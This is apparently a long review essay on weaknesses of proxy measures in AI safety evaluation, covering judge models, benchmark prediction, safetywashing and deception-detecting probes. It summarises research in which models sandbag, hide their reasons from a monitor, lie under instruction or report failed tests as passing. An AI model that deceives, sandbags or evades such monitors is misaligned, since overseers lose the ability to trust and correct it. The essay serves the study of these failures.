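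HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, changed the most. When the answers became stories, it labelled 18 of the 50 harmful ones safe instead of 6, which raised its false-negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36. It also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change may be a general shift towards "safe", but its overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. WildGuard missed 6 harmful answers instead of 1. LLaMA Guard missed no more than before but flagged 9 safe answers instead of 6. Putting the answers in bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

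The human labels hardly changed, so the test is good evidence that presentation affects these judges. But like other shifted tests, it doesn't show which cue is responsible. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were only 50 harmful answers.

### Estimating a full benchmark from 50 questions

Automated judges replace human labour, but running a model on thousands of test questions is also expensive. Benchmark prediction reduces this cost by estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The methods learn to do this from older models' complete results. Here, the full score is the target and the estimate is the proxy. A company could shorten a safety benchmark the same way.

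Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of predicting benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models for each. They first divided the models into old and new at random, so that the two groups were similar. They then used the weakest half of the models as the old group and tried to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five methods.

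| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, which models ability and question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW, which corrects the plain average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

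On similar models, the regression was clearly better than the plain average. On stronger models, its error was about three times the plain average's. Quadrupling the number of questions hardly helped, because most of the error came from the relationship the regression had learned, not from the small sample.

### How resemblance becomes a cue

A regression that fits every old model can still give the wrong score for a stronger one. Suppose half of a benchmark tests recall, the other half consists of multi-step problems, and every old model is exactly half as accurate on the problems as on recall. The correct rule averages the two accuracies. Another rule ignores the problems and multiplies recall accuracy by 0.75. The two rules agree for every old model. For example, both give 45% for a model that gets 60% on recall and 30% on the problems. But a stronger model that gets 80% on both halves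 has a true score of 80%, and the second rule gives 60%.

The old results don't favour either rule, so this is another case of underspecification. The second rule works only for models with the same pattern of strengths as the old ones. The cue is therefore resemblance to the old models, which accompanied accurate predictions in every case used to build the rule but isn't part of a model's accuracy.

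Zhang and colleagues measured resemblance by how often two models are both right or both wrong on a question, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually match in this way on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models that were less similar to the old ones. The relationship was not always strong. For the regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

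Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) makes safer use of the old results. It starts with the new model's accuracy on the sampled questions and uses predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose the new model gets 70% on 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. From the old models' results, AIPW predicts 70% on those 50 questions and 65% on the other 950. The sample therefore looks five points easier than the rest of the benchmark, and the estimate becomes 70 − 0.95 × 5 = 65.25%. If the predictions are uninformative, AIPW loses its advantage but does not become systematically wrong as the sample grows. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger models, although its average advantage was modest.

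Another way to deal with the cue is to choose which old models to learn from. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask each new model a few questions, find the old models that answered most similarly, and use those to select the remaining questions. Their method reduced the average error by 31.4% compared with the best existing method in each test. This supports the idea that resemblance matters, but the method also changes how it groups questions and calculates the final estimate, so we can't attribute the whole gain to resemblance. They also divided old and new models at random, so it's unclear how well the method works on stronger models.

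### Later models are not always stronger ones

A more recent result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill only 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing ones. After rescaling the scores, it fits the following equation:

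score = overall level + model's level + benchmark's level + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The last two terms together let a model do better on some kinds of benchmark than its general level would suggest.

With five well-chosen benchmarks, the method recovered a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 points if the five had to be cheap to run. These figures don't estimate the error on a new model, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then tried to recover and counted the known scores as predictions with no error. They caution that the result doesn't test whether one fixed set of benchmarks would work elsewhere.

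A separate test covered 27 later models, from the reasoning models that followed DeepSeek-R1 up to GPT-5.1. For each one, the method learned only from models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when the method was given one randomly chosen score from the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. If a model had 21 published scores and ten were known, the median would be the smallest of the 11 prediction errors.

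So the method has some success with later models, but the test doesn't show how well it works on stronger ones, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the models by release date, and a later model can be smaller or cheaper. They also revealed whole benchmark scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues revealed answers to individual questions, so the two sets of errors aren't directly comparable.

The two studies agree on the role of resemblance. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of the model they wanted to predict, the predictions got worse. This is better evidence than a correlation between similarity and error, because the predicted model stayed the same and only the availability of similar models changed. Predictions for the newest third of models also improved when the method learned from the middle third instead of the oldest.

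Newer prediction methods can depend on the same condition. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of a plain sample with up to eight times fewer questions. However, their mathematical guarantee assumes that the new model and the old ones are independent draws from the same distribution of models. A laboratory has little reason to assume this when it has just trained its most capable model yet.

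### When capability raises both scores

A safety benchmark can track safety across many models even if it doesn't measure safety directly. Suppose more capable models do better on the benchmark and also cause fewer accidents, because they understand instructions better. The two scores will then rise together. If capability is the only connection between them, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between benchmark B and safety property S is the product of their correlations with capability C:

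r(B, S) = r(B, C) × r(C, S)

If a benchmark and a safety property each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.64. Among models of equal capability, it is zero. A company that used the benchmark to compare a small model with a large one might get the right answer, but it would learn nothing about the safety property by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training.

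In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared how a capability score and various safety benchmarks ranked 26 chat models. To calculate the capability score, they took the models' results on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks and found the single weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

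MT-Bench, which uses language models as judges, and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, both measure how well models satisfy human preferences. Their scores had high rank correlations with capability, at 0.787 and 0.621 respectively, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615. A developer could therefore improve either score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

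A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark relies on a shortcut. If the target is whether a model carries out complicated instructions correctly, capability is part of what the benchmark should measure. If the target is how much harm someone could do by misusing the model, greater capability may increase that harm while the benchmark score improves. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between accidents and misuse. They also note that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since one that measured nothing useful could have a low correlation too.

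The *Safetywashing* figures come from models of the Llama 3 generation and earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's newer data show that general benchmark scores still move together, with two factors explaining more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they had in common. But most of those benchmarks test mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use, so the data don't establish whether current safety benchmarks follow capability as closely. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of safety benchmarks report how strongly their scores correlate with capability. The company could also have its panel examine models with similar capability but different safety training, which would be separating cases for this cue.

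### A laboratory trial beside question benchmarks

Biology benchmarks are a common proxy for whether access to a language model helps a novice do dangerous laboratory work, which is much more expensive to measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

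The researchers chose the models for their performance on biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that leading models at the time outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, experimental procedures and troubleshooting. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. People who had access to them had a success rate of 68.8% at growing cells, against 55.3% for people who didn't, although chance could plausibly explain the difference. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with access modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect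 on it or more than doubling it.

The trial was less informative than its designers hoped because so few people finished. The designers had planned for core success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%.

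Even a precise finding of no benefit would not by itself show that the benchmarks contain a shortcut. A model may answer a question correctly because it has the knowledge, and a novice may still fail to ask for that knowledge, notice a mistake in an answer or carry out the procedure by hand. The benchmark would then have measured the model's knowledge correctly, and the mistake would be treating that knowledge as a measure of practical help. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills were easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, so gaps in their knowledge probably contributed.

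The design also couldn't measure how well benchmark scores predict practical help, because it compared people who had high-scoring models with people who had none and included no group with low-scoring models. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate the help novices get because experts write the questions in technical language. The trial's completion rates can't show whether the models relied on that language, but researchers could test this by rewriting the questions as a novice would ask them, with the required knowledge unchanged. A sharp drop in scores would be evidence that the models had relied on the experts' wording.

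## What if the costly verdict is itself in doubt, as with deception?

The tests described so far rely on the panel's verdict to expose the proxy's mistakes. This works because any mistakes the panel made were unrelated to the opening words of a request. If the panel's verdict also responds to that cue, the panel and the proxy make the same mistakes, and they can agree on more new cases without the proxy being any more trustworthy.

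In the earlier calculation, agreement on one separating case favoured the harm rule by 19 to 1, because only 5% of results came out the wrong way. Suppose instead that the telltale opening sways the panel, which rules a harmless request with that opening harmful with probability q. A probe that follows harm then agrees with the panel with probability 1 − q, and a probe that follows the opening words agrees with probability q:

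likelihood ratio in favour of the harm rule = (1 − q) / q

The ratio is 19 when q = 0.05. It falls to 1 when q = 0.5, where agreement is no evidence either way, and to 0.25 when q = 0.8, where agreement favours the shortcut by 4 to 1. The company can't estimate q from the panel's rulings alone, because it would need to know which rulings were wrong.

With harmful requests, the company could at least ask outside specialists what someone could do with an answer. Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the chatbot took to be true and what it was trying to achieve, and a transcript doesn't record either. Suppose the company wants a probe for deception, so it tells the chatbot to lie in 300 conversations and tell the truth in 300 others, then labels each conversation by its instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction will match all 600 labels. It will also match the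 next 600 if the company produces them the same way, even in conversations where the chatbot disobeyed.

### Reflex, role-play and altered belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This would include a model hiding its abilities in a safety test so that its developer would release it, but not a model that is simply mistaken.

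Smith and colleagues borrow a set of levels of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, since its body misleads predators whatever it does. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but through instinct or habit. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A bluffing poker player, for example, would play differently if the opponent had seen the cards. A detector of strategic deception needs testing on tactical cases, but Smith and colleagues find that most existing examples are hard to assign to a level.

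Some apparent lies may be reflexes. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, but the model has probably just learned a response to a name, much as the dog learned to whine. A harder case is a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect the latter but say that it would take further investigation to tell.

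A verdict of deception is also in doubt when the model may be role-playing. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) casts the model as a secret service agent hiding an incident at a secure facility. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described the agent snapping to attention with adrenaline in his veins, as a short story might. Gemini may have been playing a part, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

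A prompt can also change what a model believes. A statement made under pressure is often labelled a lie because the model says the opposite in a neutral setting. This assumes that the model's belief stayed the same. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK roles, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed the model's belief, which would make the claim false but honest. They doubt that Gemini was merely obeying, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. That argument isn't decisive, since a model could treat "you are" and "pretend you are" as two different orders.

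All three problems depend on what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. We can usually guess what an animal wants and then work out what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations of the two can fit the same transcript. This leaves the labels underspecified, much like the rules a probe learns from them.

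### Five workarounds and what they leave open

One way to avoid judging intentions is to look for any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic lies, and would include many of them. However, the label still depends on what the model believes. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger phrase may know they are wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a fictional character's lines count as false statements.

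Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest, and all its deceptive examples contain words about deceiving. A probe that detected only those words would agree with the labels perfectly. More capable models may be able to deceive without writing anything revealing, and the probe would miss that deception.

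A third approach is to fine-tune a model to deceive, but this may produce only a reflex. Researchers can instead try to implant a known belief by training the model on documents from a fictional world where some false claim is true, and then train it to lie about that belief. The implanting doesn't always work, and researchers have to check it with the same methods they would use for any other belief. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, its behaviour may no longer show whether the implanting worked.

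Studying models in realistic settings gives better evidence of what they believe, because an agent that edits files or runs programs can act in ways that contradict what it says. But behaviour in these settings also has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there.

The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that such a detector might generalise, and that one might even be easy to build. They object that nobody can yet test whether it works on strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence that it does before pausing a deployment in response to an alarm.

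### Probes that learn from an instruction

Many deception probes learn from labels like those in the company's 600 conversations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They insert the same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's response to two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens of the response so that the probe can't use whether the finished statement is true or false.

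The training label records only the instruction, since the model didn't choose what to say. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe still reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. These tests have little in common with statements about whales, so the probe had learned something that transferred. But they also report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Smith and colleagues question the insider-trading label as well, because the model in that test is playing a trading bot with an elaborate persona and may be treating the scene as fiction.

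Natarajan and colleagues tried many other instruction pairs on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, and tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets. Sixteen of the pairs named a particular type of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment.

| Instruction pair used in training | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 | – |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
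| Best type-specific pair for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing every probe's results on it. Luck explains only part of the gain, because the probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But changing the instruction changes both the intent it is supposed to produce and the words the model has just read, so a probe that detected traces of those words would also depend heavily on the instruction pair.

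To check whether the type-specific probes could be matched to types of deception in advance, the team generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matched probe ranked among the top three for 8 types and beat the default probe for 12. However, the researchers obtained the lies by instructing the model to commit each type of deception, though with different wording from the training prompts. Good results therefore don't show that the probes would detect the same type of deception when the model hasn't been told to deceive.

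### How a pooled score hides a weak one

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) uses probes to decide which of a model's responses need expensive review during training. When the probes were trained and tested on prepared responses from the same dataset, their AUC exceeded 0.98 for every model. The team also built a dataset from the models' own responses. To get enough lies, they usually added a request such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but 27% to 29% of the lies came without one.

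A single AUC for such a mixture can conceal a large difference between prompted and unprompted lies. It averages over all the lies, so if a share s of them are unprompted, and the honest responses used for comparison are the same, then

pooled AUC = s × AUC on unprompted lies + (1 − s) × AUC on prompted lies

Suppose 28% of the lies are unprompted, and a detector has an AUC of 0.60 on those and 0.97 on the rest. Its pooled AUC is then about 0.87, although it does little better than guessing on unprompted lies. If only 5% of the lies were unprompted, the pooled AUC would be about 0.95. Deployed models would rarely receive an explicit request to deceive, so the AUC of 0.60 is more relevant for most uses.

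Prompted lies may be easier to detect because of how the models wrote them. One reply in the dataset describes a nervous smile and then a lowered voice, like Gemini's secret service agent. The deceptive replies were also shorter on average. The smaller model's averaged 222 tokens, against 274 for its other replies. The models saw the request to deceive only while writing, but a detector could still pick up its effects on their style.

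A good detector could still score low on unprompted lies if the labels contain errors. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, a language model judged which responses were deceptive, and it could have made mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 unprompted responses are lies, and the judge mislabels 5% of the lies and 5% of the truthful responses. It will label about 48 real lies and 48 truthful responses as deceptive. A perfect detector would rank the real lies above the truthful responses but could do no better than chance on the truthful ones mislabelled as deceptive, so its AUC would be about 0.75. Among prompted responses, where lies are common, the same judge's errors would lower the score much less. When the team checked a similar judge against a human on 50 responses, the two agreed on 86%.

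Pooling can also make a detector look good when it can't tell lies from honest answers. For example, a model might be told to lie in one group of responses, 90% of which are lies. In a second group of the same size, it isn't told to lie, and 10% are lies. A detector that responds only to the instruction gives every response in a group the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 within each group but 0.90 across both. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns that a pooled AUC partly measures which prompt produced the response, and reports that one of its scores for a Qwen model rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the pool grew to include instructed falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids the problem in one of its tests by comparing lies only with honest answers from the same condition.

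### The instruction, or one kind of deception?

These results could mean that the probe detects the instruction to deceive, which is a shortcut. They could also mean that deception is several different things inside a model, and that the probe correctly detects one of them. Under either reading, the probe would miss unprompted lies, so those misses can't show which is right. The table also includes the cases in which the model disobeys.

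| The probe detects… | Told to lie, lies | Told to lie, tells the truth | Not told to lie, lies | Not told to lie, tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the instruction | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| instructed lies only | flag | pass | pass | pass |
| lies of every kind | flag | pass | flag | pass |

An honest answer given under an instruction to deceive is a useful test because it separates deception from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar case. A system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation even if that meant downplaying information, and a customer asked whether the company had known about faulty software before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies classified it correctly. The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

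One answer is weak evidence, and pressure alone doesn't explain the scores on a whole dataset. On the part of MASK that asks about known facts, the default probe's AUC was 0.374, which means it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. MASK puts the model under pressure whether or not it ends up lying, so a probe that detected only the pressure should have scored about 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role, which would lead it to score an honest spokesperson as deceptive. The best type-specific probe reached 0.697 on the same data.

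*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the best evidence against the simple instruction reading. Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B some scenarios that instructed it to deceive and others that only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the instructed lies had an AUC of 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. No response in the spontaneous set followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe that detected only the instruction could not have identified the lies there. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.999 on the instructed ones.

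Luikham also compared the directions in the activations that separate deceptive from honest responses. In the layer where the probes did best, the cosine between the spontaneous and instructed directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions would give about 0.011. The directions in the two settings are therefore related but far from identical. Probes that classified lies by type transferred badly. One trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest responses.

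It is less certain that the shared component is deception. Luikham labelled the spontaneous responses with a language-model judge, which sometimes counted a response as an omission just for leaving out details the user didn't need. A probe that responded to missing detail could agree with this judge without detecting any intent to mislead. Luikham checked the judge by hand on 120 responses and agreed with it on 85% for fabrication and 82% for omission. But he used only the information the judge had, so he could have made some of the same mistakes. The study also covers only one model.

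The strongest evidence that lies differ comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). They trained probes on truthful and deceptive answers about facts in a system prompt, then tested them on cases where a model denies having hazardous knowledge that it has shown elsewhere. On Mistral Small 3.1, five types of probe, each at two depths, had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on part of the denial dataset reached 0.94 or 0.95 on the rest. The lies were therefore easy to separate from the honest answers, but the transferred probes usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive.

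Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of an ordinary fabrication. The reversal could also come from a cue. Truthful answers in the training data often admit to a problem, while deceptive ones tend to be cheerful, and a denial of knowledge may resemble an admission. On Gemma 2 27B, the same five types of probe scored between 0.35 and 0.54 with ordinary activations, so the near-complete reversal isn't a general property of language models. The labels are also questionable. Smith and colleagues point out that refusal training sometimes leads models to deny abilities they plainly have, and that nobody knows whether the models are aware of doing so. If they aren't, these denials are closer to the dog's whining than to deliberate deception.

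Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrication, exaggeration and omission, separately and together. No single type was best on every test, and the full mixture was not best on any. Mixing should have helped if probes failed only because their training data contained too few kinds of lie, so this result favours the view that deception is several things. However, the team did no significance tests, and the datasets differ in style and subject matter as well as in kind of lie.

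Neither reading alone fits all of these results. To tell them apart for a given probe, researchers could collect many responses to the same instruction to deceive, including some in which the model told the truth, and calculate the AUC within that group. An AUC near 0.5 within the group but a high one on pooled data would show that the probe detects the instruction. A high AUC within the group but a low one on unprompted lies would support the view that it detects instructed lies specifically. The honest responses would have to match the lies in length and style, because a short refusal is easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to honesty. Researchers would also have to label each response by what it claims, not by the instruction, and use a question where the model's knowledge isn't in doubt.

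### Working without a trusted verdict

Researchers can learn something about deception without trusting any single label by changing the model's situation and observing how it responds. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, the company could tell the model in a system prompt that Alice has the correct answers in front of her. A model that gives wrong answers in order to mislead her would then have little reason to continue, while one that has learned a response to her name would probably carry on. The company could also vary what a lie would achieve or who would find out. A consistent pattern over hundreds of such changes would be better evidence of a tactic than a judgement about one transcript. Interchange interventions apply a similar idea to a network's internal states.

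The method has limits, because a new prompt may also change what the model believes or make the scenario look like fiction. Tasks that involve actions help with this. If a coding agent runs tests that fail and then reports that they passed, its report contradicts a result it has just received. Smith and colleagues consider contradictions between actions and assertions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, although even these could come from a habit that training happened to reward.

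It also helps to use several kinds of label whose errors have different causes. Suppose two kinds of label are each wrong on 10% of honest responses. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of honest responses, but if both depend on the same cue, that figure could be 10%. A human and a language model that read the same transcript may well share a cue. A judge's reading, the instruction the model received and a record of its actions are less likely to share one. Luikham's transfer results are useful partly because the labels came from the instruction in one setting and from a judge in the other. He suggests that the judge's noisier labels may even have helped, by making his spontaneous probes rely less on features peculiar to their setting. Cases where the labels conflict deserve the closest investigation, since at least one label must be wrong. Anomaly detection needs no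 labelled lies, but it flags unusual behaviour rather than deception specifically.

Until better labels exist, developers can limit their claims to the deception they have tested. The company might say that its probe distinguishes lies from honest answers when its current chatbot has been told to lie about known facts, and report the AUC for that condition. Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organisations to decide which type of deception worries them, build a probe for it and test it on matching scenarios. This advice is hard to follow for strategic deception, because Smith and colleagues say nobody can label those scenarios with confidence. It is easier to follow for behaviour that people can check directly, such as a coding agent changing a test so that its faulty program passes.

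## What mechanistic evidence would rule a shortcut out?

Testing outputs can't expose a cue that doesn't vary across the test cases, such as how plainly paid writers state a harmful purpose. Mechanistic evidence, which is about the internal steps that produce a proxy's output, might expose it. If the company knew that its probe's score depended only on what a request would help someone do, it would have a reason to trust the probe on requests unlike those it had tested.

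The evidence would have to identify an internal representation R, a part of the network's activations whose value varies with some feature of the request, and support four claims about it.

| Claim | What failure looks like in the harmful-request probe |
|---|---|
| 1. The proxy's output depends causally on R | R is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, but changing it doesn't change the score |
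| 2. R follows the causes of the target property, and not the cue, when the two come apart | Adding "Give instructions for" to a question about bread raises R |
| 3. No other internal path carries enough influence to change the output | With R held fixed, changing the opening words still flips some outputs |
| 4. Claims 1 to 3 hold on the cases where the proxy will be used | They hold for short requests, but something else determines the score in long prompts full of code |

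No single source states all of this standard. Claims 1 and 2 draw on research into causal abstraction, the study of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes the computation inside a network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes its main test. Claim 3 draws on *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing a whole explanation at once. It also draws on *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which proposes formal tests of whether a small part of a model preserves a behaviour and how far the behaviour is confined to that part. Claim 4 comes from an older debate in the philosophy of science about applying a causal finding to a new population.

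### Information that a proxy doesn't use

Researchers often look for a representation by training a second classifier to read it from the activations. If the classifier can tell which requests begin with "Give instructions for", the activations contain that information, but the harm probe may ignore it. Suppose only two numbers describe each request at the probe's layer: h, which is high when the request is harmful, and c, which is 1 when it has that opening. A classifier can read c perfectly whether the probe's score is h or c, and both scores would give the same outputs on the company's 600 requests.

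With a linear probe, the last step, from activations to score, is simple arithmetic. If the activations move by d at every token, the score changes by w·d, where w is the probe's weights, so a change at right angles to w has no effect on the score. But this doesn't explain how the chatbot produced the activations that w picks out. It may have computed them mostly from the opening words, and the company has to intervene in earlier layers to find out.

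*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines the features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations, and shows that correlation can be an unreliable guide to whether a model uses a feature. In one realistic configuration, 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation were candidates for what the paper calls "acting on noise". The paper also distinguishes between using a feature to read a concept and using it to change the model's behaviour. In five cases, one worked well and the other scored exactly zero.

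Conversely, a token where a probe performs poorly can still supply a direction that changes the model's behavior. In Luikham's study of deception, a probe at the last token of the prompt barely beat chance at predicting which responses would be deceptive when the model had no instruction to deceive (balanced accuracy 0.530, against 0.5 for guessing). Yet directions computed from that token were the most effective for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Subtracting the direction computed from uninstructed deception turned 86.2% of the fabricated answers into honest ones.

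Random directions of the same strength did this to 35% of them, so such experiments need a control. Luikham's result shows only that failing to decode something at one position is weak evidence that the position doesn't affect the behaviour. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the last prompt token this way, because Luikham added the directions at every token.

### Removing a representation or replacing it

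The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a representation and see whether the output changes. Suppose the representation R is about 8 for harmless requests and 12 for harmful ones. Researchers could set R to 0, but no request produces that value, so a change in the output might only show that the network malfunctions on strange inputs. Setting R to the average, 10, is less extreme, but it removes the variation in R that later layers normally receive. Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces R with its value on another, randomly chosen request. R then keeps its usual range of values but no longer depends on the current request.

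Activation patching is more specific because the researchers choose which input the replacement comes from. They run the network on two inputs and save its internal states. They then rerun it on one input, replace one state with the corresponding state from the other run, and let the later layers continue as usual.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, did this with three models that handle both images and text. The models had to judge whether an image and a prompt were safe together. In some pairs the image stayed the same and one word of the prompt changed. For example, one picture was safe with a question about plugging in a computer and unsafe with the same question about a finger. The researchers moved states from the safe run into the unsafe one and measured

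recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to "safe". If the probability is 0.9 in the safe run, 0.1 in the unsafe run and 0.5 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5.

In the early layers, patching the changed word recovered nearly the whole difference, while patching the last token of the input did almost nothing. This pattern reversed between half and three-quarters of the way through each network, sometimes abruptly. In Gemma 3 12B, for instance, recovery from the last token rose from 0.496 to 0.813 in a single layer. Editing the image instead of the prompt produced much the same pattern.

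This is good evidence for claim 1, that the verdict depends on these states. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that this evidence doesn't show the states are necessary, and that a weak effect at one position doesn't rule out that the information is spread over several. The pairs also don't settle claim 2. The word and the correct verdict always changed together, so a model that treated "finger" as more dangerous than "computer" in any picture could produce the same result. To rule that out, the researchers could pair both questions with a picture in which neither is dangerous.

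*SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, has a similar gap in its evidence. It multiplied the activation of one safety-related feature by five on 20 pairs of answers about safety and 20 pairs from ordinary chat. It treats the feature's selective activity on the safety pairs as evidence against a merely spurious signal. But a feature that responded to the distinctive vocabulary of safety conversations would be selective too.

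### Comparing swaps with an algorithm

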